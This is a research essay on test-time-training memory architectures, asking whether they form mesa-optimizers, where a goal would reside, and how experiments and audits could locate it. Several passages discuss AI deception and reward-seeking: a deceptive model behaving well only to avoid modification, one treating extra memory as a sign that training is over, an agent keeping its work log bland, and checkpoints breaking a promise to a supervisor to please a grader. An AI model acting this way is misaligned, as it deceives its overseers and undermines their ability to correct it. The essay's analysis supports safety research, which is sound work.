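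The experimenters should run the test both on models trained only on fixed text and on agents trained over long episodes of their own outputs. If the agents prefer easy inputs, that preference could come from the outer loop, as in the log example. If the fixed-text models showed a preference that followed the inner loss and switched tools when the reports did, it would be much harder to explain, because neither the inner gradient nor the outer training would have rewarded it.

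## Does the answer change when the inner loss is itself learned?

One reason for not calling the memory a mesa-optimizer was that programmers wrote its inner loss. But they wrote a formula, and outer training determines some of the quantities in it. Designs differ a lot in how much they leave to training.

In TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP, the inner loss for a token x is

‖M(θₖx) − θᵥx‖²

where outer training learns the matrices θₖ and θᵥ, which compute the key and the value. Sun and colleagues call these matrices "hyper-parameters" of the inner loss, meaning settings that the inner loop takes as given. Each choice of matrices defines a different memorization task, and outer training selects one task from this family. The family is narrow, because every task in it asks the memory to return one linear function of a token when given another. In a model of 125 million parameters, the finished design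 reached a perplexity of 11.09, against 15.23 for the linear attention it started from, although 0.90 of that gain came from changes elsewhere in the network.

In 2023, Sun and colleagues had divided the work differently. Their memory had to reconstruct each token from an altered copy. They fixed the target, the token itself, while outer training learned how to alter the copy and how to decode the memory's output. They call such a task "aligned" with the main task if getting better at one improves the other. Researchers had previously designed these tasks by hand, with a lot of trial and error, but Sun and colleagues let outer training find one by lowering only the error on the main task. Their best version recognized objects from individual pixels with 65.2% accuracy, while the better of two forms of linear attention reached 53.7% with a little over half the computation.

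### GradMem: reconstructing the text

Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026), in *GradMem*, use a memory made of a few vectors that the model reads before the rest of its input. The system takes up to five gradient steps on these vectors to store a text, and then has to answer a question without seeing the text again. For a memory M and a text with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the inner loss is

−Σ log p(tᵢ | M, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

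The inner loss is the error in predicting each token of the text from the memory, M, and the tokens before it. The outer loss is −log p(answer | M, question). Outer training learns the memory's starting vectors and the model used to compute both losses, but it can't change the inner loss's targets, because that loss covers every token in the text.

Outer training still influenced what the memory stored. In the main test, each text was a list of random key-value pairs, and each question gave a key and asked for its value. The trained memory reconstructed values better than keys, although the inner loss weights them equally. This is probably because only the values appeared in the outer loss, so outer training found a starting point from which a few gradient steps stored values first.

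With 96 pairs and five gradient steps, GradMem answered 88.4% of questions correctly, compared with 12.9% when the network wrote a memory of the same size in an ordinary forward pass. The inner loss alone doesn't explain this success, because with 16 pairs and one gradient step, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 3.0% when the researchers stopped backpropagating fully through the inner step during training.

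### TTT-E2E: predicting the next token

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* presents a system called TTT-E2E, which uses the same kind of loss in both loops. The model is a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 or so tokens. Its memory consists of ordinary feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network, and everything else stays frozen while the model reads. If W stands for the memory's weights, the inner loss on token xₜ is the usual next-token error:

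ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, W)

After each batch of b tokens, the memory takes one gradient step on the average loss in that batch:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

The outer loss is the average of ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁) over every token in the text, so it scores each token with the weights the memory had before training on that token's batch. Outer training learns the starting weights W₀ and all the frozen weights.

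In a 760-million-parameter model, the next-token loss was 2.827 with no inner loop, 2.818 with a memory that binds keys to values, and 2.805 with TTT-E2E. These differences are small, but they exceed the roughly 0.001 that the researchers treat as noise. At three billion parameters, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and processed the longest texts 2.7 times faster. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind full attention as texts got longer.

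TTT-E2E weakens one of the strongest objections to the mesa-optimizer label, that the inner loss never compares the model's possible outputs. Its inner loss directly scores the probabilities that the model outputs. But outer training learns no part of this loss, because the developers wrote the same formula into both loops.

The two objectives differ even when they use the same formula. The inner step lowers the loss on tokens the model has already read, while the outer loss scores predictions of tokens the memory has not yet trained on. For example, suppose the memory is a single number that serves as the prediction, the sequence alternates between 1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The memory starts at 0 and reads a 1. A step of size one half moves it to 0.5, which lowers the loss on that 1 from 0.5 to 0.125. But the next number is −1, and the update raises the loss there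 from 0.5 to 1.125. Outer training adjusts the slow weights so that fitting past tokens helps predict later ones, but it can only do this for texts like those it trains on.

When TTT-E2E writes a long text, it also trains its memory on its own words once they fill a batch. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) does something similar on purpose by training a model on several reasoning attempts before it writes a final solution. A model's outputs can therefore affect the text its inner loss is later computed on. However, TTT-E2E's outer training used fixed text, so it never rewarded the model for writing easily predicted text.

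The inner loss can also use a target that is a compromise between a learned value and the next token. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) keeps a separate write inside the network, but its target is a linear projection of the model's own internal state at the next position. This raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, an existing language model, by 5.6 points on questions about long documents.

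### Hope: a memory that helps set its own targets

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, leave more of the inner loss to be learned. In Titans, fixed slow weights compute the key, the value, the step size and the amount of forgetting. In their new model, Hope, small memories compute these quantities, and the memories themselves change as the model reads:

k = Mₖ(x), v = Mᵥ(x), η = M_η(x), α = M_α(x)

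Each memory M, including the main one that the network reads from, then computes its own target from v and updates itself toward that target:

v̂ = M(v)

new M = M(αI − ηkkᵀ) − η × gradient of ½‖M(k) − v̂‖²

The first term keeps a share α of the old contents and weakens whatever the memory holds at k. In Titans, α was the share erased. The second term is the usual gradient step. The designers still chose the squared error, the update rule and the structure of each memory. Outer training learns each memory's initial state, and after that the targets and step sizes depend on what the model has read. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) write in *Introducing Nested Learning* that Hope can "essentially optimize its own memory".

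At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.39, compared with 15.60 for Titans and 17.92 for a transformer. Hope also contains feedforward layers that update at slower rates, so the self-generated targets can't account for the whole improvement. The targets do seem to matter, because when Behrouz and colleagues removed the changing value projection, average perplexity rose from 12.24 to 13.90, the largest increase from any part they removed. Removing the slower layers raised it to 13.04.

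| Design | Target of the inner loss | What sets the target | Does the inner loss score token predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP | A value computed from the token | Outer training | No |
| The 2023 design | The token itself | The designers | No |
| GradMem | Every token of the stored text | The designers | Yes, for the stored text |
| TTT-E2E | The next token | The designers | Yes |
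| Hope's memories | A value computed by the memory | Outer training at first, then also the text | No |

An inner loss would best support the label if it scored token predictions and training determined its targets. None of these designs has both features. The inner losses in GradMem and TTT-E2E score token predictions, but people chose the targets. In the designs where training determines the targets, the inner loss scores only what a memory returns inside the network.

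### Why outer training does not favor a low inner loss

Setting every value and the memory's starting weights to zero makes the inner loss zero but leaves the memory useless. Outer training moves away from this solution, as a single write shows. Suppose the memory starts empty, the key has length 1, the step size is one half, and the rest of the network needs the memory to return 1 at that key. After one write of the value v, the memory returns v/2, so let the outer loss be ½(v/2 − 1)². At v = 0 the inner loss is 0 and the outer loss is 0.5. The outer loss falls as v grows, reaching zero at v = 2. There the inner loss is 2 before the write and 0.5 after it, so outer training has raised the inner loss, because a harder target made the memory useful.

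The 2023 design doesn't have this shortcut because its target is the token itself. If outer training set its decoder to zero, the memory would receive no gradient and store nothing, and the inner loss would stay at half the average squared length of the tokens. So a useless memory can have zero inner loss in one design and a large inner loss in another. Outer training would move away from both, since neither helps with the main task.

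Hope's memory helps to compute its own target, so a different shortcut would be to make that target easier. The update doesn't do this, because it treats the target as a constant. Suppose the memory multiplies its input by a single number m, with m = 1, k = 1, v = 3, α = 1 and η = 0.5. Its output at the key is mk = 1, and its target is mv = 3. The update moves m to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. For the same token, the output is now 1.5 and the recomputed target is 4.5, so the error has grown from 2 to 3. A step that accounted for its own effect on the target would have lowered m, since the output and the target are both zero at m = 0.

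*Optimization Encoders* (2026) points out that outer training can shape what the inner loop builds even when the two losses measure different tasks. *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026) extends this to the inner loop's training data. In that paper, a model generates its own practice examples, and training rewards it for those that would lower the outer loss.

The two losses can still fall together. In GradMem's retrieval tests, accuracy rose as the inner loss fell, and taking more gradient steps than in training often helped. Extra steps had made the models in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* worse. The difference makes sense, because a GradMem memory that can reconstruct a list of pairs contains the answer to any question about it. On ordinary language, training with more steps helped GradMem a lot on questions about single sentences, but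 not on short stories where the model had to combine several facts.

### When the memory stores the wrong things

Outer training makes a memory store what helped on the training texts, which may not be what a new text requires. GradMem's memory, for instance, learned to favor values because every training question asked for a value. If a user gave it a value and asked for the key, it would probably do worse, even though its inner loss trains it to store both.

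One could call this inner misalignment. *Deep Learning for Physicists* stresses that a mesa-objective and the training loss only have to agree on the training data, and compares this to an image classifier that learns to call white animals dogs. A value projection trained on novels can fail in the same way on a spreadsheet, where the memory still stores features accurately but those features no longer help. The agent that sought red things was worrying because it, too, stayed competent while pursuing the wrong target.

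The other reading is that the model has learned features that don't generalize, as any neural network can. An ordinary attention layer takes no gradient steps, but its learned value projection can also pick out the wrong features on unfamiliar text, so the failure doesn't require an inner loop. The inner loop also doesn't make the failure much more dangerous, because a memory with the wrong contents gives the rest of the network less useful numbers and does nothing to keep its targets from being corrected.

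This second reading fits the present designs better. TTT-E2E's failures are especially hard to describe as a conflict between two objectives, because both loops use the same formula. In one test, three-billion-parameter models had to find a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. Full attention succeeded 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%, about the same as the 7% that its limited attention window achieved without an inner loop. Training a memory to predict text does little to make it keep an irrelevant string, so TTT-E2E performed badly on a task that its training hadn't prepared it for.

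Researchers could test the misalignment reading more fairly by asking a trained GradMem model for keys instead of values and gradually increasing the number of inner steps. If its answers got worse as the inner loss fell, optimization would be moving the memory away from what the task needs. If they stayed poor or slowly improved, the memory would only have learned to prioritize the wrong information. Running more steps than in training would be less of a concern than usual, since extra steps can help GradMem on familiar questions.

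### What would make a learned loss goal-directed

Learning the inner loss removes one reason for refusing the label. Nobody specified the targets that Hope's memories will compute halfway through a book, and researchers would have to inspect the running model to find them. It would therefore be misleading to say that programmers wrote that objective, even though they wrote the squared error. But the loss still only measures whether a memory returns v̂ at k, and learning v̂ doesn't add a term for what happens outside the computation.

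Putting the memory inside an agent doesn't add a goal either. *METTA* (2026) uses a key-value memory in agents trained by reinforcement learning to adapt to new tasks, and its inner loss is still the error in predicting a value from a key. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) comes closer, because its inner loop uses the consequences of the system's actions to correct an internal estimate of how its surroundings respond. But correcting the estimate doesn't rank one action above another, and the outer loss rewards the system for matching known correct actions.

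The form of the loss matters less than what its target represents. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), the inner loss is again a squared error with a learned target, but a network computes the target from the agent's observations and rewards, and the agent uses it to train its estimate of future reward. A fast-weight memory could also learn to predict reward if each key described a situation and a possible action, and each value was the reward that followed. An agent that looked up each possible action and took the one with the highest predicted reward would be choosing actions for their expected effects. But the squared error would still only make the predictions accurate. A memory that correctly predicted a reward of 3 for one action and 1 for another would have an inner loss of zero whichever action the agent took.

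For the inner loss itself to be goal-directed, lowering it would have to shift the agent's choices toward actions with better expected results. Reinforcement learning researchers have built inner loops that do this. *Meta-Learning via Learned Loss* (2019) trains a neural network to serve as the loss for updating an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) learns a whole update rule, selected to maximize the reward earned by agents trained with it. If a language model's memory contained part of its policy, and a learned loss of this kind updated that memory during use, the inner loop would be steering the model toward outcomes. Researchers would then have good reason to ask which outcomes the learned loss favored, and whether it still favored them in situations that training never covered.

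## If the system has a goal, is it in the network that reads the memory?

The surrounding network is the obvious place to look for a goal. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026), the slow weights construct the memory's update and use the memory's output, and the outer loop trains them to improve results on the task. In designs like that of *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), the memory resets to a learned starting point before each new text, so a tendency that the model shows in every text must come from something the outer loop trained.

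A robot experiment shows how much the second job matters. In *T4CT*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied robot controllers that store camera images in a fast-weight matrix. In one simulated task, the robot sees a colored cube, the cube disappears, and the robot has to pick the same color from five cubes. They first trained a controller by a standard method, which mixes a demonstrated movement with random noise and trains the network to recover the movement. Afterward, a simple classifier could read the color from the memory with 97% accuracy, but only 39% of the robot's actions went to the right cube (chance was 20%).

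The training method explains the gap. Even when the mixture was half noise, it revealed the demonstrator's choice of cube 81% of the time, so the network could do well in training without using its memory. Na and colleagues then added a second prediction, which the network had to make without seeing the demonstration. With this change, 96% of actions went to the right cube. Both controllers had stored the color, but only the one trained with the second prediction had slow weights that reliably used it.

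The outer loop also trains how the system writes to memory. When the researchers stopped the outer loss from propagating back to the previous write, average success on five tasks fell from 85.6% to 69.6%.

The surrounding network therefore has to take part in pursuing any goal the model has, but the goal may not be stored there. Hubinger and colleagues apply "mesa-optimizer" to the whole network, so using their term doesn't require locating the goal in one part. People who want to find, change or check for a goal do have to know where to look, and there are at least three possibilities.

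### A goal in the slow weights

Suppose outer training has produced a delivery robot that takes each parcel to the person named on the label. Its memory stores where people are sitting today. If someone writes the wrong desk into the memory, the robot will go to the wrong desk, but it will still be trying to deliver the parcel. The goal is in the slow weights, and the memory supplies facts. The agent that learned to keep its work log bland would also have its goal in the slow weights, because outer training gave them that tendency.

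Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SReWAM*, built a robot controller that seems to fit this description. It receives its instruction in words, and its fast-weight memory stores features of what the cameras have seen. The researchers let the memory build up over four observations and then changed its contents. The robot succeeded 78.28% of the time with its own memory, 77.33% with the history cleared and 76.48% with a swapped history. They call these results exploratory and did not establish that the differences were statistically significant. We would expect a small loss if the memory adds useful detail to a task that the network receives from elsewhere, but we would expect similar numbers if the network mostly ignored the memory.

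### A goal stored as content

A booking agent reads the instruction "find the cheapest flight", followed by hundreds of pages of schedules. By the time it has to choose a flight, its attention layers can no longer access the instruction, which remains only in the memory.

A memory can store a goal even though its own loss isn't one, and the two-number memory is an example. The network writes 1 at key A = (1, 0) if the instruction is to book the cheapest flight and −1 if it is to book the fastest. Before each booking, the slow weights read the memory at A and choose the cheapest flight if the result is positive and the fastest if it is negative. The inner loss is zero after either write. The system can therefore pursue either of two conflicting aims with the same slow weights and the same inner loss, depending on a number in the memory.

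Storing an unrelated fact can change that number, because nothing in the update keeps it fixed. Suppose the memory is at (1, 0), so the agent is looking for cheap flights, and the network then stores a temperature of −2 at key B = (0.6, 0.8). The memory returns 0.6 at B before the write, so the error is 2.6. With a step size of 1, the delta rule moves the memory to (−0.56, −2.08). It now returns −2 at B, as the inner loss requires, but it returns −0.56 at A, so the agent starts booking the fastest flights.

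One could object that "cheapest" was never the agent's goal, only a fact about what the user wanted. Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two ways a mesa-optimizer could come to contain the base objective. It could internalize the base objective, with training adjusting the mesa-objective until the two match. Or it could model the base objective, representing what training rewards as part of its knowledge of the world, while its own objective may be something else. That knowledge can arrive through the model's inputs, as everything in a fast-weight memory does.

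The paper also describes corrigible alignment, in which a model's objective is to follow the description it has stored. The objective has come to "point to" the stored information. The booking agent works in much the same way, except that its slow weights point to a user's instruction instead of the base objective. A deceptive agent could have the same memory contents, such as "the developers want cheap flights", but book those flights only so that the developers won't modify it. Looking inside the memory would not tell these agents apart, because they differ in how their slow weights use what is stored there.

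We also can't assume that the slow weights contain goals and the memory contains knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues note that training can give a model information about the base objective without that information becoming part of the mesa-objective. For example, it might only affect which tasks the model expects to receive.

It can be unclear whether to call something in the memory a goal or a fact. When Na and colleagues replaced the robot's memory with one from an episode with a different color, but kept the camera image the same, 95% of actions went to the cube of the new color, compared with 16% for the controller trained by the standard method. One could say that the memory contained the goal of reaching the red cube, or that the slow weights contained the goal of matching the color shown earlier and the memory supplied the color. The second description seems more natural for a robot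 that always fetches cubes. But if an assistant would carry out almost any instruction, its slow weights reveal very little about what it is currently trying to do. The more aims the slow weights would let a system pursue, the more sense it makes to say that its current goal is in the memory.

### A plan that needs both parts

The memory and the surrounding network can also build a plan together. Suppose a corridor has five squares, with an exit at square 5. The memory contains one number for each square, stored at orthogonal keys so that writing one doesn't change the others. The exit starts at 1 and the other squares at 0. At each step of computation, the slow weights read the numbers for a square's neighbors and write 0.9 times the larger one as that square's number.

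The rule writes 0.9 for square 4 and then 0.81 for square 3. An agent on square 2 can now compare square 1, which has 0, with square 3, which has 0.81. It moves toward the larger number and reaches the exit.

The plan to follow this route exists only when the slow weights and the memory work together. The slow weights alone don't contain the route, since the same rule would lead to an exit at the left end of a different corridor. The memory's numbers aren't a route by themselves either, because a network that moved toward smaller numbers would use them to walk away from the exit. The aim of reaching an exit is still in the slow weights, which give exits a value of 1.

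*From Memories to Maps* (2025) found something similar in transformers that learn new tasks from experience in their input. Each stored memory contained both a record of an experience and the results of computation that helped with later decisions. Hubinger and colleagues had this benefit in mind when they suggested that the ability to save intermediate results favors mesa-optimization.

They were also concerned about memory that lasts from one episode to the next, where an episode is a single run of a task. In 2019 they called such an architecture "completely hypothetical". With memory across episodes, a deceptive model that had not yet inferred exactly what training rewards could build on its earlier reasoning, perhaps faster than training could correct its objective. A memory that resets before every text prevents this accumulation, but it can still change a great deal within a text while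 the slow weights stay fixed. For example, a memory that updates every 16 tokens updates 2,000 times over a 32,000-token text. Some designs do combine information across episodes, including *METTA*, which starts its fast-weight memory afresh in each one.

### Plans in a recurrent state

The clearest evidence that a network can build a plan in its changing state comes from an agent trained to play Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies this agent, which learned by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves without being given a planning algorithm or a model of the game. The agent has three recurrent layers, each with a state that it updates three times before every move.

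The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the agent's future behavior from this state. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board, and their predictions formed routes connecting boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the predictions became more accurate, as they should if the agent was using the extra time to improve a plan.

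Next, Bush and colleagues changed the plans. They made levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the state at squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, while random patterns of about the same size succeeded in 28% to 34%. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

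When the edits worked, the agent still put every box on a target. The edits changed the plan in the recurrent state without changing the aim, which suggests that the aim was in the fixed weights or in some part of the state that the edits didn't affect. This is close to the corridor example, but the agent's recurrent state isn't a test-time-trained memory, because its updates don't take gradient steps on an inner loss. The researchers also repeated part of the edit at every move, so the experiment doesn't show that a single change to the state would have lasted.

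### Beliefs about the grader

The other relevant experiment tests how a model uses information about its grading. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

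They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded one style of code, such as for-loops, while users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies follow whatever they believe the grader rewards, that belief must be affecting their behavior. Telling the models only about the grader had not worked in earlier tests, because a model could infer that users wanted the same thing.

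The researchers did this with four checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from a single run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average, while the way they resolved conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

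The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The belief made a difference of 16 percentage points at an early checkpoint and 78 points at a later one. Both checkpoints had read the same documents, so the increase seems to come from how the later weights use information about the grader. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb documents better, and found that none adequately explained the increase.

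This looks like the combination that Hubinger and colleagues described, with a representation of what training rewards and a separate tendency to act on it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model treats the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a way to get something else. The researchers also put the beliefs in the model's weights through ordinary fine-tuning, not in a test-time-trained memory. They chose fine-tuning partly because a model that read such claims in a prompt might disbelieve them or recognize a test. An experiment that put the beliefs in a fast-weight memory would face the same difficulty, because that memory stores what the model reads.

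No one appears to have published a search for plans or reward-seeking in a model with a test-time-trained memory. The experiments by Na and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues come closest, but they tested whether the memory affects a robot's success or its choice of target. The agents in *METTA* would be a natural place to look for plans.

### Tests that would locate a goal

To find out what a goal depends on, researchers have to change one part of the system and keep the rest fixed. Reading the goal from the memory with a probe would not be enough. The robot that went to the right cube only 39% of the time had the right color in its memory almost every time.

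| Test | If the goal is in the slow weights | If the goal is stored in the memory | If both parts build a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in the memory from a run with a different instruction | The agent keeps its aim but may use the wrong facts | The agent takes on the new aim | The agent keeps its aim but follows a plan for another situation |
| Reset the memory partway through | The agent keeps its aim and looks up the facts again | The agent falls back on default behavior until it sees the instruction again | The agent keeps its aim and starts planning again |
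| Keep the memory and change the slow weights | The aim can change | The aim stays the same if the new weights still act on stored instructions | The plan fails unless the new weights use the stored numbers in the same way |

The simplest swap uses two runs of one model. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) replaces the contents of a memory when the network reads it, and leaves the query, the weights and all the earlier computation unchanged. It warns that a single wrong memory isn't a sufficient control, because it will differ from the right one in several ways. For the booking agent, experimenters should try one replacement from a run with the same instruction and different schedules, and another from a run with a different instruction and the same schedules. If only the second changes what the agent is looking for, the instruction is responsible for the change.

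The experimenters also have to make sure the model can't reread the original instruction. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) transplanted internal states between histories in which objects change places. If the history contained enough information to work out where the objects were, the model's reasoning rebuilt the old state and undid the transplant. A booking agent that can still read the instruction might do the same. The swap would then seem to have no effect, and the experimenters could wrongly conclude that the goal was in the slow weights.

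The same paper describes a subtler problem with its first design, which moved all 144 objects it was supposed to move. When the researchers asked the model what the last change in the history had been, it gave the transplanted version all 48 times. The transplant had replaced the model's record of the text, so the researchers discarded that design. After a swap, experimenters should therefore ask the booking agent what its instruction was. If it reports the new instruction and follows it, the memory contains a record that the slow weights act on. If it correctly reports the old instruction but pursues the new aim, the memory contains something more like an aim of its own.

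Swapping memories between two different models is harder, because a memory is only useful to a network that reads it at the right addresses. If a second booking agent looked for its instruction at (0, 1), it would read 0 from a memory of (1, 0) and get no instruction. Experimenters could avoid this by starting with one trained model, freezing every part that writes to or reads from the memory, and training the rest into two agents with different aims. If both agents kept their aims after the swap, the aims would be in the slow weights, and if they exchanged aims, the aims would be in the memory. If both agents stopped working, the test wouldn't show where the aims are.

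Even if swapping the memory changed an agent's aim, that wouldn't rule out a second copy of the aim elsewhere. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reports a similar limit. When one internal state was replaced in a transformer that runs its layers repeatedly, the rest of the computation followed the new state. The paper concludes that the state was sufficient to drive the computation, not that it was a unique code.

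Resetting the memory is easier, but a lower score afterward is hard to interpret. When Na and colleagues reset the memory before every call to the controller, average success fell from 85.6% to 33.2% on one set of tasks and from 78.4% to 1.3% on another. A robot could fail because it lost a fact, an instruction or its progress through a plan, and the repeated resets gave it no chance to recover. A single reset halfway through a task would be more informative, because the experimenters could watch what the robot did next. A robot that still had its goal might go back to look for the missing information, while one that had lost its goal would have no reason to.

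For the third test, experimenters could save several checkpoints from the outer loop and give each the same filled memory. As with the swap between models, they would have to freeze the parts that write to and read from the memory. If the memory contained a statement about what a grader rewards, and later checkpoints followed it more closely, the outer loop would have strengthened the tendency to act on it. This would be a fast-weight version of Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

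### What an audit of the slow weights would miss

An auditor who examined only the slow weights of the delivery robot could in principle find its goal. With the booking agent, the auditor might find the rule that reads the memory at A and chooses a flight by the sign of the answer. The auditor would then know which aims the agent could have, but not which one it has now. Nor could the auditor tell that a temperature had reversed the aim halfway through a document, because the slow weights would be the same before and after. In the corridor case, the auditor would find a sensible rule for planning but no route.

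An auditor who examined only the memory could make the opposite mistake and find a stored aim that the slow weights never act on. The audit has to test the filled memory together with the network that reads it. It should also check which inputs can write near the address of an instruction, since those inputs might change what the agent tries to achieve.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum essay about models that keep learning, makes this point more broadly. Many safety methods assume that a model's weights stay fixed after release, so that developers can shape its behavior in training and look for failures before anyone uses it. If models learn during use, the essay predicts more emphasis on monitoring them as they run, limiting what online learning can change, and investigating incidents. With designs like Hope, in which most of the weights can change during a session, auditors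 would have even less to examine before release.

Resetting the memory before each text limits the problem, because a stored aim lasts only as long as the text. That protection would disappear if developers kept the changes to the memory. The essay describes a scenario in which companies pay for models that continually learn from their code and internal documents and keep what they learn. Hubinger and colleagues point out that having more memories than in training is a change in a model's situation, and that a deceptive model could use it as a sign that training is over. Testing such a model with a nearly empty memory would provide little evidence of how it behaves after months of use.
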